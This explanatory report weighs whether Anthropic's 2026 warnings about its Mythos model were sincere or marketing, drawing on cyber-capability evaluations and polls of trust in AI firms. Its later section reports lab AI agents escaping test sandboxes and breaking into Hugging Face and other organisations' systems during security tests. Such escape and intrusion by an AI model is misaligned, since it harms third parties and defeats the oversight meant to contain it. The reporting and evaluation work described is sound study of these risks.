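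The public release lasted three days. On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and its unfiltered version, Mythos 5. Anthropic said it could comply only by switching both models off for everyone. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a client guide from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, described the order as an escalation in the use of export controls against AI models. The interruption was temporary, and by October Anthropic was offering Mythos 5.1 to security professionals who passed its checks.

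### How a warning can also advertise

A warning that a product is dangerous usually implies that it is powerful. This is especially true of warnings about hacking, because a model that can find a flaw for an attacker can also find it for the software's owner. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's technical account of the model, says that the same improvements made Mythos better at both repairing and exploiting flaws. Anthropic could hardly have described the danger without also describing something that companies would pay for.

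Brian Phillips, a writer for The Ringer, argued that warnings about dangerous models are meant as advertising. In a column on his article, Jim Naureckas of the media watchdog FAIR quotes Phillips's comparison with Ford, whose chief executive does not give speeches about how many more people a new truck will kill. Phillips thought AI companies talk about danger because they are selling investors a story about revolutionary power. A product that makes life a bit easier but has many faults "is not a trillion-dollar sales pitch". He added that talk of danger may make people dislike the industry, but it also stops them from asking whether the products are any good.

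The marketing researchers Marian Friestad and Peter Wright developed a theory of how people react when they suspect a sales pitch. In *The Persuasion Knowledge Model* (1994), they proposed that people draw on three kinds of knowledge when someone tries to persuade them: knowledge of the topic, knowledge of the speaker, and "persuasion knowledge", meaning beliefs about which tactics persuaders use and why. People acquire these beliefs over a lifetime of dealing with advertisers, salespeople and one another.

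Persuasion knowledge can change what a message means to someone. A shopper may take a salesperson's compliment as friendliness until he learns that staff are trained to flatter customers. After that he hears the same words as a sales technique, and he may also reinterpret earlier compliments. People who recognise a tactic can still decide that it is fair and accept the message, and Friestad and Wright did not claim otherwise.

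Their model was about marketing rather than safety warnings, but it fits the reaction to Mythos well. Most readers don't know enough about operating systems to judge whether a flaw is serious, so they rely on what they know about Anthropic and about publicity. Some had learned from GPT-2's release that a lab might announce a model, decline to release it because of the danger, and then release it some months later. When Anthropic did something similar in 2026, those readers recognized it as a publicity tactic.

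The model describes how people interpret messages, and their interpretations can be wrong. Readers who recognise a tactic have a reason to look for evidence that doesn't come from the speaker, but they can't infer from the tactic what that evidence will show.

### The critics' case

The announcement contained a good deal that had little to do with warning anyone. Anthropic wrote that Mythos had the highest scores of any model on a range of programming tests. It listed the prices partners would pay once their credits ran out and the cloud services where they could buy access. It also argued that the new dangers were another reason for the United States and its allies to keep "a decisive lead in AI technology". Partners needed to know the terms, but readers had some reason to think this was a product launch.

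Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, criticised the evidence as vague. Carlini and colleagues partly conceded this. More than 99 per cent of the vulnerabilities had not yet been repaired, so the researchers withheld details that would have helped attackers, and they acknowledged that this made some of their claims "difficult to verify". They estimated that Mythos had found more than a thousand further critical flaws, based on 198 reports that contractors hired by Anthropic had checked by hand. The contractors gave 89 per cent of these flaws exactly the same severity rating as Claude had. However, Anthropic sent the flaws it considered most severe to human reviewers first, so the 198 were probably not typical of the rest.

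One of the three examples in the announcement was less alarming than it looked. Mythos had found a flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used program for processing video, that people and automated tools had missed for 16 years. According to the technical account, the flaw was not critical and would probably be hard to exploit. The example is good evidence that Mythos can read code closely, but weaker evidence that it could cause a disaster.

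Marcus wrote that two months after the warning, the world had not ended, and Anthropic had "tacked some guardrails on" and put the model on sale. His first point is weak because Anthropic had restricted the model to selected organisations, so one would expect no disaster whether or not it was dangerous. His second is stronger, and he could have quoted Anthropic to support it. On 2 June, seven days before releasing Fable 5, the company wrote that a general release would require strong safeguards against misuse, which it and, to its knowledge, all other developers had "yet to develop".

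Anthropic was also asking people to trust it to guard a dangerous tool carefully, a week after it had accidentally published the source code of Claude Code. The leak had no bearing on what Mythos could do, but it made it harder to accept Anthropic's view that it was the right company to decide who should have the model.

Critics including David Sacks, then advising President Trump on AI, accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture". Small explains the phrase as using safety warnings for marketing, but seeking rules that burden competitors is a different aim from attracting customers. Either aim would give a company a reason to exaggerate the danger.

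### What outsiders could test

Some of the evidence did not depend on trusting Anthropic. The developers of OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, repaired a 27-year-old flaw that Mythos had found. It would have let an attacker crash any machine running the system by connecting to it. For many flaws that it couldn't yet describe, Anthropic published a hash, a short code computed from a document about the flaw. Anyone who later receives the document can recompute the code and confirm that Anthropic hasn't altered the text since April. Anthropic promised to publish each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw, and outsiders can check whether it does.

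The most useful independent tests came from the AI Security Institute, a British government body that evaluates advanced models. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. In the first, the model had to break into a small system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. No model could complete the expert-level versions of this task before April 2025, but Mythos succeeded in 73 per cent of its attempts.

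For the second kind, the institute built simulated company networks, which it calls cyber ranges. A model starts with access to the network and has to complete a long chain of steps to take it over. One range, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps, and the institute estimated that a human expert would need 20 hours to finish it. Mythos was the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16. Mythos didn't finish a second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. It got stuck on the ordinary office systems that come before the equipment.

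In May the institute tested a newer version of Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and published the results in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. The table gives the number of attempts in which each model completed the whole attack.

| Range | Mythos, first version | Mythos, newer version | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | None | 3 of 10 | None |

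The institute also estimates the longest task, measured by the time a human expert would take, that a model can complete with a success rate of 80 per cent. In February it calculated that this length was doubling every 4.7 months. Both Mythos and GPT-5.5 then did much better than the trend predicted. Mythos solved all six of the longest tasks, each of which would take an expert at least eight hours, on every attempt. The tasks were too easy to show how much better it was, and the institute did not yet know whether progress had sped up permanently.

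The institute explained the limits of these results. The simulated networks had no defenders watching them, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. The institute could therefore say that Mythos could attack small, badly protected networks once it was inside, but not whether it could attack well-defended ones. With only ten attempts, a difference between six successes and three could also easily be luck.

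The Decoder reported that GPT-5.5 and Mythos had each completed about 22 steps of The Last Ones. This gave sceptics a good argument. If anyone could buy a model as capable as the one Anthropic was restricting, either the restriction was pointless or the danger was small. In *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI explained that this comparison used an early version of Mythos. The partners in Project Glasswing had received a stronger version.

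Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests, most of which measure how well a model builds exploits, into a single index. The partners' version of Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a plausible range of three to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Mythos's lead agrees with the reason Anthropic's researchers gave for restricting it. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that they had worried most about its ability to turn vulnerabilities into complete attacks. In an earlier Anthropic experiment, reported by Carlini and colleagues, Opus 4.6 built a working exploit for the Firefox browser only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos did so 181 times.

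Epoch AI was less sure that Mythos was much better at finding vulnerabilities. At 21 large organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded in May was 262 per cent above the average for 2025. But Anthropic had just given its partners up to $100 million in credits to look for flaws, and older models might have found many of the same ones with the same funding. When Mythos examined curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than the AI tools he had already used. Epoch AI concluded that the model's abilities were not just hype, though it could not confirm that Mythos was a big advance in every respect.

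### Sincere warning or sales device?

If Anthropic issued the warning only to sell its products, events should have gone differently than if it believed what it said.

| | If the warning was sincere | If it was only a sales device |
|---|---|---|
| Independent tests | Testers find unusual skill at attacking software | Testers find little that older or rival models can't do |
| Restricted access | Defenders get the model first, and Anthropic gives up revenue | The restriction is short and costs Anthropic little |
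| Public release | Anthropic waits for safeguards against the danger it described | Anthropic releases the model when it suits sales |
| If the warning becomes expensive | Anthropic stands by it | Anthropic plays the danger down |

The tests are strong evidence against the theory that the warning was empty. Anthropic had said the model was unusually good at building exploits, and Epoch AI found the clearest advance in that skill. The British institute had no product to sell, and its results could have embarrassed Anthropic.

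The restriction on access is harder to interpret. Anthropic gave up two months of public sales of its best model, but nobody outside the company knows how much it could have earned. If it was already struggling to meet demand, as one commenter said when the draft leaked, it might not have had enough computers to serve the public anyway. The $100 million in credits also cost Anthropic less than $100 million if it charges more for the model than it spends on running it. The first partners included some of the world's richest software companies, which are valuable customers to impress. Anthropic later included water companies and hospitals, which fits a defensive purpose better than a publicity campaign, although it could serve both.

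The record on the public release is also mixed. Fable 5's filters addressed the danger Anthropic had described by sending cybersecurity requests to a weaker model. Testers from the British and American governments and from private organisations had spent thousands of hours trying to get round the filters, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), so Marcus's phrase about tacking on guardrails understates the work. But much of this testing took place in the weeks before the release, when Anthropic was telling the public that adequate safeguards did not exist.

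An innocent reading of that statement is that Anthropic meant safeguards precise enough to let honest defenders use the model's full hacking skills while stopping attackers. Fable 5 avoided the problem by blocking nearly all such work, and Penn admitted that it would also block some harmless requests. Anthropic could have explained this when it released the model. It had also filed confidentially for its share listing just over a week earlier, which gave it a commercial reason to hurry.

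When a government order stopped its sales in June, Anthropic sought to reassure people about Fable 5. It said officials seemed to have reacted to a narrow method of getting past the model's filters, which had exposed a few minor flaws that were already known. It added that other public models, including GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws without any trick, and that its safeguards made Fable 5's risks "comparable to the risks of existing models already deployed across the industry". A cynic will notice that Anthropic emphasised danger in April, when this attracted attention, and reassurance in June, when the danger was costing it money.

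The two statements are consistent, because the first was about a model without the new filters and the second was about a model with them. Anthropic had also said at the launch that no safeguard was perfect. But its defence depended on the filters working, and the government had not published its evidence, so outsiders could not tell whose assessment was right. The episode also fits badly with the theory that Anthropic was using fear to get the regulation it wanted. It had asked for a transparent process based on technical facts, but received an order at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon without a detailed explanation.

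The evidence shows that the warning had some basis, but it doesn't rule out a commercial motive. A company can believe its product is dangerous and also see that saying so will help sell it. A chemical manufacturer that labels a solvent "for professional use only" is warning amateurs, but it may also attract customers who want the strongest solvent. The leaked draft had already combined the warning with praise for the model. Anthropic probably didn't have to choose between protecting people and promoting itself, so outsiders can't tell from this decision which it cared about more.

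### The cost of ignoring a correct warning

Someone who runs a hospital's computers doesn't need to know why Anthropic issued its warning. They need to decide whether to do anything about it. Suppose, with invented figures, that the hospital could spend $50,000 on installing security updates faster, and that this would prevent a loss of $5 million if the warning is right. Spending the money makes sense if the chance that the warning is right is greater than the cost divided by the loss:

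50,000 / 5,000,000 = 0.01, or 1 per cent

A hospital manager who is 90 per cent sure the warning is only advertising should still pay for the updates, because avoiding a 10 per cent chance of losing $5 million is worth $500,000. This calculation assumes that the updates would work and that the hospital would not otherwise have made them.

By the same reasoning, legislators should want much stronger evidence before they pass a law that allows only a few approved companies to train advanced models. Such a law would burden the public much more than a software update, would be difficult to reverse, and might enrich the company that gave the warning. Distrust of Anthropic is therefore a good reason to be careful about what it asks for, but it doesn't justify leaving a known type of weakness unrepaired.

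People who dismiss the warning as an advertisement for Mythos may also overlook dangers from other models. In June, Anthropic predicted that many other companies would have models of this class within six to twelve months and might release them without safeguards. Anthropic has an interest in that forecast, but GPT-5.5 had already completed one of the British institute's simulated attacks. Defenders who wait for proof of a real attack will have less time to repair their systems, and Anthropic says that checking and repairing flaws already takes longer than finding them.

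Each time a lab warns of a danger that doesn't appear, people have more reason to ignore the next warning. Some of the disbelief that met the warnings about Mythos was a delayed effect of the false alarm over GPT-2. Labs can reduce this disbelief by giving warnings that outsiders can test and by announcing in advance what would have to change before they release a model. In April, Anthropic gave warnings that outsiders could only partly test, and it described its conditions for release only in general terms.

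After its April test, the AI Security Institute advised organisations to install security updates regularly, control who can get into their systems, and keep thorough logs. These measures also help against human attackers, so an organisation that took them would have benefited even if Mythos had turned out to be no more dangerous than GPT-2.

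## How many people distrust AI companies, and did these events cause it?

Seventy-four per cent of Americans say they do not trust the people who run AI companies, according to a Quinnipiac University poll of 1,202 adults conducted from 24 to 27 September 2026 and reported in Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026). The main polls of 2026 included no direct question about the companies' safety statements, so it is harder to say how many people disbelieve them. Opinion of AI was already poor before the leaks and policy changes, so it is also hard to attribute the distrust to those events.

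### What the polls measure

Polls and news reports often mix four attitudes: fear of AI, distrust of its answers, distrust of the companies, and disbelief in what the companies say about safety. An engineer may rely on a chatbot all day and still think its maker is reckless, while someone else may fear AI because they believe the companies' warnings.

Pollsters have tracked fear of AI for years. Pew Research Center (2026) asks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reported that 52 per cent of 3,488 adults were more concerned than excited in late June 2026, and 9 per cent were more excited than concerned. The question doesn't mention companies, and a respondent may be thinking of homework or job applications rather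 than a catastrophe.

Other pollsters asked about danger more directly. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published on 18 September, reported that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 73 per cent were concerned that future systems could threaten humanity's existence. In an AP-NORC Center poll, published in October in AP's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026), 64 per cent thought AI was developing "too fast".

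Distrust of AI's answers is separate from distrust of AI companies. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 1,397 adults by telephone between 19 and 23 March and asked how much of the time they could trust information generated by AI. Twenty-seven per cent said hardly ever, 49 per cent said only some of the time, and 21 per cent said most or almost all of the time. *As more Americans adopt AI tools*, an article reposted by BusinessGhana, combined the first two groups and described them as people who "don't trust AI". But "some of the time" is a sensible answer about a tool that is often right and sometimes wrong, and it doesn't show whether someone trusts the company that made it.

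Interviewers in the same March poll asked whether "people or organizations that represent your interests" were leading AI development. Only 5 per cent said yes, 47 per cent said no, and 46 per cent said they didn't know enough to say. The widely quoted 5 per cent figure therefore doesn't mean that the other 95 per cent distrust the companies. The question also measures perceived benevolence more than perceived honesty, since a person may consider a company truthful and still think it works for its shareholders.

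The 74 per cent figure from September comes from a question about trust in the leaders of AI companies. The 47 per cent figure from March comes from a different question, so the 27-point difference does not measure a rise in distrust.

Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), based on research with Bentley University, reports that 27% of Americans said they trusted businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly. The question covers any business that uses AI, including banks and supermarkets, so the result is weak evidence of what people think of AI labs.

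### Whether people believe the safety statements

The Reuters/Ipsos poll of 17 to 20 September comes closer to measuring distrust. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that 73 per cent of 1,277 adults worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent AI from causing serious harm to society. Many of them probably rejected the labs' reassurances, but someone who fully believed Amodei's "We Must Pace the Frontier", published a week earlier, might have given the same answer.

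In May, the political consultancy Slingshot Strategies quoted one of Elon Musk's warnings about AI to poll respondents and asked for their reactions. According to its *Focus Poll* (2026), the warning persuaded many of them, but a majority did not trust Musk to manage the risk. Musk owns an AI lab, so this is a rare case of a pollster asking about a lab leader's warning. He is also a divisive political figure, so opinions of him may not carry over to Amodei or Altman.

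None of these pollsters asked anything like, "When Anthropic says its new model is too dangerous to release, do you believe it?" A good survey would ask about warnings and reassurances separately, because people may believe one but not the other.

Quinnipiac's September results suggest that many Americans do make this distinction. Seventy-three per cent were concerned about an existential threat, and 74 per cent distrusted the companies' leaders. Some people must have given both answers, and the smallest possible overlap is:

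73 + 74 − 100 = 47 per cent

So at least 47 per cent of respondents shared the fear the labs have expressed but distrusted the people who run them. They may have formed that fear without listening to the labs. Still, the view that talk of danger is only a sales pitch seems to be less common among the public than among the critics who write about Claude Mythos. Labs will probably find it harder to convince the public that their precautions are adequate than that AI is dangerous.

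### Opinion before and after the leaks

Americans became much more worried about AI long before 2026. In the Pew series that McClain and Park describe, the share who were more concerned than excited was 37 per cent in 2021, 38 per cent in 2022 and 52 per cent in 2023, and it has stayed between 50 and 52 per cent since. In May 2023, Reuters' *AI threatens humanity's future, 61% of Americans say* (2023) reported that most people in a Reuters/Ipsos poll believed AI could threaten civilisation.

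Distrust of technology executives is also old. In August 2023, 82 per cent of voters told YouGov that they did not trust these executives to regulate themselves, according to a list of polls compiled by Public Citizen, an advocacy group. YouGov ran the poll with the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, which campaigns on the issue, so a more neutral question might have produced a lower figure. The poll took place a month before Anthropic published its first RSP, so respondents could not have been reacting to the loss of the pause pledge.

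Quinnipiac released its spring poll on 30 March 2026, between the leak of Anthropic's website files and the leak of Claude Code, but the interviews had ended three days before the first leak. The 5 per cent figure therefore cannot be a reaction to either leak.

The March interviews did follow Anthropic's removal of the pause pledge on 24 February. Before the removal, between 13 and 16 February, YouGov (2026) found that 58 per cent of Americans trusted AI not much or not at all. Another YouGov poll ran from 31 March to 2 April, while the Claude Code leak was in the news. Of the 1,099 adult citizens surveyed, 64 per cent had little or no trust in AI to make ethical decisions. That poll can't show whether the leak had an effect, because it measured this trust only once.

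The Reuters/Ipsos polls have the most useful dates because they fall before and after these events. Ipsos (2026) surveyed 1,272 adults between 20 and 22 March, just before the first leak, and asked, "How would you describe the impact artificial intelligence (AI) is having on society today?" Thirty-six per cent said negative, 9 per cent said positive, and 54 per cent chose "mix of positive and negative". In August the negative share was again 36 per cent. By then people could have heard about both leaks, the warning about Mythos, the hidden limit in Claude Fable 5 and the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents.

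In September the share rose to 39 per cent, the highest in the series. But each poll has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points, and the margin for the difference between two polls is larger than for either alone:

√(2.8² + 3.0²) ≈ 4.1 percentage points

The 3-point rise could therefore be due to chance. If the rise was real, its timing fits the late-summer news better than the March leaks. In September, an Anthropic researcher resigned with a warning about human extinction, and the labs called for a slowdown.

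The table compares the polls that asked the same question before and after the leaks.

| Answer | Before the leaks | After the leaks | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 50% (June 2025) | 52% (June 2026) | McClain and Park |
| AI is having a negative impact on society | 36% (March 2026) | 36% (August), 39% (September) | Ipsos, The Straits Times |
| AI will do more harm than good in my daily life | 55% (March 2026) | 53% (September) | Quinnipiac University, Claims Journal |
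| Oppose a new AI data centre in my community | 65% (March 2026) | 72% (September) | Quinnipiac University, Claims Journal |

Only opposition to data centres changed by more than the margin of error, so the leaks probably didn't have a large effect on what Americans in general think of AI.

The events could have had a smaller effect, or one limited to opinion of Anthropic. The polls in the table are about AI, so a person could lose faith in one company without changing any of these answers. Gallup did ask about companies, and the share who trusted businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 31 per cent in 2025 to 27 per cent in 2026. Gallup called this "not a large decline", and trust was still higher than in 2023 and 2024. The two surveys were a year apart, so it is unclear whether trust fell before or after March.

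The figure may also have stayed steady because two effects cancelled out. According to Quinnipiac, the share of Americans who had used AI for research rose from 37 to 51 per cent in the year to March 2026. If familiarity makes people less afraid, bad news may have kept concern high when it would otherwise have fallen. The polls neither rule this out nor provide evidence for it.

These events could affect trust only among people who heard about them. In the September Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69 per cent said they had followed the news about labs calling for a slowdown. News of a packaging mistake in a programming tool, or of a new version of a long policy document, probably reached far fewer people.

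### Jobs, data centres and distrust of institutions

The largest recent change in the Quinnipiac polls came before the leaks. Between April 2025 and March 2026, the share of Americans who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44 to 55 per cent. Some of the increase came from people forming an opinion, since the share without one fell from 18 to 11 per cent. Over the same period, the share who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 56 to 70 per cent.

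Those two increases could have a common cause, but other polls suggest that worry about jobs may also have contributed. McClain and Park found that 71 per cent of Americans expected fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64 per cent in 2024. Among adults under 30, the figure rose from 61 to 73 per cent. General concern about AI also rose most in this age group, from 39 per cent in 2024 to 55 per cent in 2026, while it fell among people aged 50 to 64. Gallup found that trust in businesses' use of AI dropped from 30 to 20 per cent among adults under 30 in one year.

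Young adults may also follow technology news more closely, so this pattern doesn't rule out the leaks. But fear for their careers is a simpler explanation, since it doesn't require many of them to have heard about Anthropic's source code. In June, after a wave of AI-related job cuts, Reuters' *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out* (2026) reported a poll in which 53 per cent of Americans feared AI could cost them or someone in their household a job. Fewer people worried about their own jobs. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 30 per cent of employed adults were concerned that AI might make their job obsolete, up from 21 per cent a year earlier.

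Data centres give people a local reason to resent the industry. When Quinnipiac offered opponents three possible reasons, 72 per cent chose electricity costs, 64 per cent water use and 41 per cent noise. The list did not include the safety of the models, so it can't show how many people oppose data centres because they fear AI. At about the same time, the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found 49 per cent opposed and 30 per cent neutral, while Quinnipiac found 65 per cent opposed. Polls that offer a middle answer usually find less opposition, which is another reason not to compare figures from different polls.

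Many Americans also distrust institutions that have nothing to do with AI. In the March survey by Ipsos, 61 per cent had an unfavourable opinion of the House of Representatives and 62 per cent of the Senate. In an NBC News poll of 1,000 registered voters around the start of March, voters did not trust either political party to deal adequately with AI (Washington Times, 2026). Some of the distrust of AI executives may therefore be distrust of powerful people in general. To measure the part specific to AI, a pollster would have to ask the same people the same question about other powerful people, such as the heads of oil and drug companies.

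The leaks and policy changes still gave people who already distrusted the labs better arguments. Since February 2026, people who expected Anthropic to abandon a promise under pressure have had an example to cite. This may have made their distrust firmer or better founded without changing the poll percentages, because a pollster who offers only "trust" and "do not trust" counts a vague suspicion and a well-informed objection the same way.

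### Opinion outside the United States

Americans are unusually worried about AI. *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence* (Faverio and Kikuchi, 2026) reports that concern was lower in many of the 24 other countries Pew surveyed. People in those countries use many of the same products, so the difference suggests that national conditions, such as politics, job markets or press coverage, affect opinion of AI at least as much as anything the labs do.

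International surveys often measure trust in governments instead of companies. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes a Pew survey of 25 countries in 2025. In the median country, 53 per cent trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, compared with 37 per cent for the United States and 27 per cent for China. The report also cites a multi-country survey in which trust in governments to regulate AI averaged 54 per cent and was much higher in Singapore (81 per cent) and Indonesia (76 per cent).

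These figures are indirectly relevant to trust in the labs. A Singaporean who doubts a company's safety statement may still feel protected because the government can check it, but an American who trusts neither the company nor the government lacks that reassurance. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 74 per cent of Americans said their government was not doing enough to regulate AI.

### What Reddit posts reveal about users and developers

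Researchers can also study what people write without being asked. Pessianzadeh and colleagues collected posts from 39 Reddit communities and paid people to label 2,690 of them. Five readers judged whether each post expressed trust in generative AI, distrust, both or neither. The researchers kept the 2,227 posts on which at least three readers agreed, and used them to choose a language model to label the rest. On posts it had not seen, the best model recognised distrust and trust fairly reliably but was poor at recognising posts that expressed both.

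The model classified 31 per cent of all posts as expressing trust, 26 per cent as expressing distrust, 1 per cent as both and 41 per cent as neither. Trust was somewhat more common than distrust throughout late 2022 to mid-2025, although distrust spiked around an OpenAI developer event in late 2023.

The finding that trust was more common than distrust may depend on how the posts were labelled. In the posts that people labelled, distrust was more common, at 44 per cent against 36 per cent for trust. The researchers had discarded posts on which readers disagreed, which may explain some of the difference.

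Among the reasons for distrust, the model found complaints about unreliability in about 56,000 posts, about incompetence in 42,000, and about dishonesty in only 18,000. A post could count in several categories. Most Reddit users who distrusted AI seem to have been annoyed that it didn't work well, which is different from disbelieving a safety framework. However, both the human readers and the models had trouble recognising comments about integrity and transparency, so the study may undercount moral objections. Users who cited the companies to explain their attitude expressed distrust more often than trust.

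The study also provides some evidence about software developers. It used the model to guess what kind of person wrote each post. Posts attributed to developers, academics and other technology professionals expressed more trust than distrust, while those attributed to the general public expressed more distrust. These posts predate the leaks, but researchers could apply the same method to posts from spring 2026 to see whether developers' views changed.

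### Why angry forum threads are not public opinion

Programmers who were angry about the Claude Code leak were probably more likely to comment on Hacker News than those who shrugged and went back to work. An example with invented numbers shows how much this can matter. Suppose 1,000 developers read about a leak and 100 of them are angry. Half of the angry readers comment, but only 2 per cent of the other 900 do. The thread then has comments from 50 angry people and 18 others:

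50 / (50 + 18) = 0.74

Seventy-four per cent of the commenters are angry, but only 10 per cent of the readers are. With ten times as many readers, the thread would be ten times as long but just as unrepresentative.

Pollsters try to avoid this by choosing whom to ask. Quinnipiac calls randomly generated phone numbers, and Ipsos uses a panel it recruited at random. Some of the people chosen refuse to take part, so polls can be biased too, but polls do reach people who would never have raised the subject.

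Forum users also differ from the public in how much they know about AI. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 64 per cent of people who said they knew a great deal about AI thought its developers did not represent their interests, compared with 29 per cent of those who said they knew hardly anything. In the second group, 69 per cent said they didn't know enough to judge. Even if every Hacker News reader had commented, the thread would have overstated how many Americans had formed an opinion of AI companies.

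## Did admitting failures and asking for a slowdown make the labs more believable?

From July 2026, the labs admitted that AI agents under test had broken into other organisations' systems, and their leaders asked for AI development to slow down. No one appears to have measured whether this made the labs more believable. Most of the critics who responded by name treated both as support for what they already thought. But some of the pauses that followed required real sacrifices, which is hard to reconcile with the view that the warnings were only talk.

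### Break-ins by the labs' own agents

An AI agent is a model that works through a task by itself, using tools such as a web browser. Labs test how well their agents can attack software, and they try to seal these tests off from the internet. In July, OpenAI's agents got out of a test and spent about two and a half days inside Hugging Face's systems. *OpenAI, Anthropic Reveal Their Models Breached Organizations* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that Hugging Face announced the break-in in mid-July and that OpenAI took nearly a week to say its models were responsible. According to OpenAI's August technical report, the attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and the company did not work out until 20 July that its agents were probably behind it.

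Anthropic then looked for similar incidents of its own. On 30 July it announced that Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations during security tests involving a partner company, Irregular. Anadolu Agency reported that the tests dated back to April.

More incidents came to light in September. According to AP, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had probed US government websites over the summer. *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) mentions a report that an OpenAI model had breached an Australian health-system database, but doesn't give a date or say who revealed it.

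| Lab and target | When it happened | When the lab knew | When it became public | Who spoke first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 16 July (the attack), about 21 July (OpenAI's role) | Hugging Face |
| Anthropic, three organisations | From April | Late July, exact date unclear | 30 July | Anthropic |
| OpenAI, US government websites | Summer | Unclear | By 25 September | OpenAI |
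| OpenAI, Australian health database | Unclear | Unclear | By 29 September | Unclear |

Anthropic pointed out two differences between its incidents and the attack on Hugging Face. It had found its own incidents, whereas OpenAI had spoken only after Hugging Face did. And Claude had reached the internet through a connection someone left open by mistake, while OpenAI's agents had escaped by exploiting an unknown software flaw.

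Both points seem to be true, but the dates make Anthropic look worse than its comparison does. OpenAI admitted its role about eight days after the attack ended, and a day or so after it worked out what had happened. Anthropic was also quick once it started looking, but by then some of its tests were about three months old. Anthropic did better on who spoke first, but OpenAI admitted its role sooner after the break-in. Neither company noticed what its agents were doing at the time, which is a more serious failure than a slow announcement.

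The open connection also resembles Anthropic's two accidental leaks in March. Three simple mistakes in different parts of the company suggest carelessness more strongly than one mistake with three consequences would. The open connection was also worse than the leaks because other organisations bore the consequences.

Mousicos compares only OpenAI and Anthropic. A lab that has announced no break-ins may not have looked for any, as Anthropic apparently had not until OpenAI's admission. A lack of such announcements from Google or Meta would therefore be weak evidence that their tests are better sealed.

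### Did it help to speak first?

The events of July don't show whether people thought better of a company for confessing before anyone accused it, though it seems natural that they would. None of the main polls of 2026 asked people to compare the two announcements, and press coverage is a poor measure of public opinion.

Mousicos was somewhat harsher about OpenAI, which she said "stepped out of the shadows", than about Anthropic, which spoke first. Anthropic may have earned some credit for this, but she covered both companies in one article, under the heading "AI Models Are Breaking Free – Can We Trust Them?", and concluded that both sets of incidents raised the same worry about autonomous systems.

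The two cases also differ in too many ways for a fair comparison. OpenAI's agents broke out of their test, while Claude's test had been left open. Hugging Face is well known, and Anthropic's announcement came second, when the idea of an escaped agent was no longer new. Any of these could explain a difference in how people reacted. Kim and colleagues' experiments with the accountant accused of filing an incorrect tax return don't settle the question either, because they varied whether she apologised or denied the accusation, not whether she spoke before her accuser. To isolate the effect of timing, researchers would have to describe the same break-in to two groups and change only who announced it.

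An experiment would have to measure belief in the danger of AI separately from belief in the lab's ability to control it, since an escape, like the break-in at OpenAI that summer, can strengthen one belief and weaken the other. According to an analysis in the Hindustan Times, Amodei's "We Must Pace the Frontier" gives the attack on Hugging Face as one of the main reasons for slowing down. The attack could make a reader find that argument more convincing but trust OpenAI less.

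In August, OpenAI published its report on the attack alongside reports from METR and Redwood Research, which studies ways to keep AI systems under control. This may matter more than OpenAI's initial delay of a few days, because it gave outsiders accounts from people who did not work for the company. An early announcement, however honest, gives them only the company's version.

### Warnings in the season of share sales

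The calls for restraint began before the break-ins. In June, Anthropic published a paper called "When AI builds itself", about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO* (Stan, 2026) describes how both companies warned within a fortnight that AI was advancing faster than regulation could keep up. In the same fortnight, both released their most powerful models yet, offered developers free tools, and submitted confidential drafts of a share prospectus, the document that describes a company's business and risks to possible investors.

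Anthropic announced its filing on 1 June and OpenAI announced its own on 8 June. Direct Message News' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang calls AI extinction talk 'complete nonsense'* (2026) cautions against reading too much into them. Anthropic had not yet set a price or number of shares, and OpenAI said it might stay private for a while. Neither filing shows that executives disbelieved their own warnings.

The coincidence of dates is also less surprising than it seems. Amodei had published a long warning in January, and Anthropic had issued another, about Claude Mythos, in April. At that rate, a filing in almost any month would have fallen close to a warning. The filings can't explain why the companies started warning people, but they may have affected what the companies emphasised and when.

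Talk of catastrophe may not help to sell shares. Trevor Noren of the investment research firm Sage Road Research told the Los Angeles Times, for *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing* (2026), that misbehaving models raised doubts about whether the AI companies could keep growing. He said small investors who were paying attention had "every reason to question that path". Warnings would attract investors who are more impressed by the models' power than worried by their danger. There are probably some, but Noren's comment shows that warnings can also put investors off.

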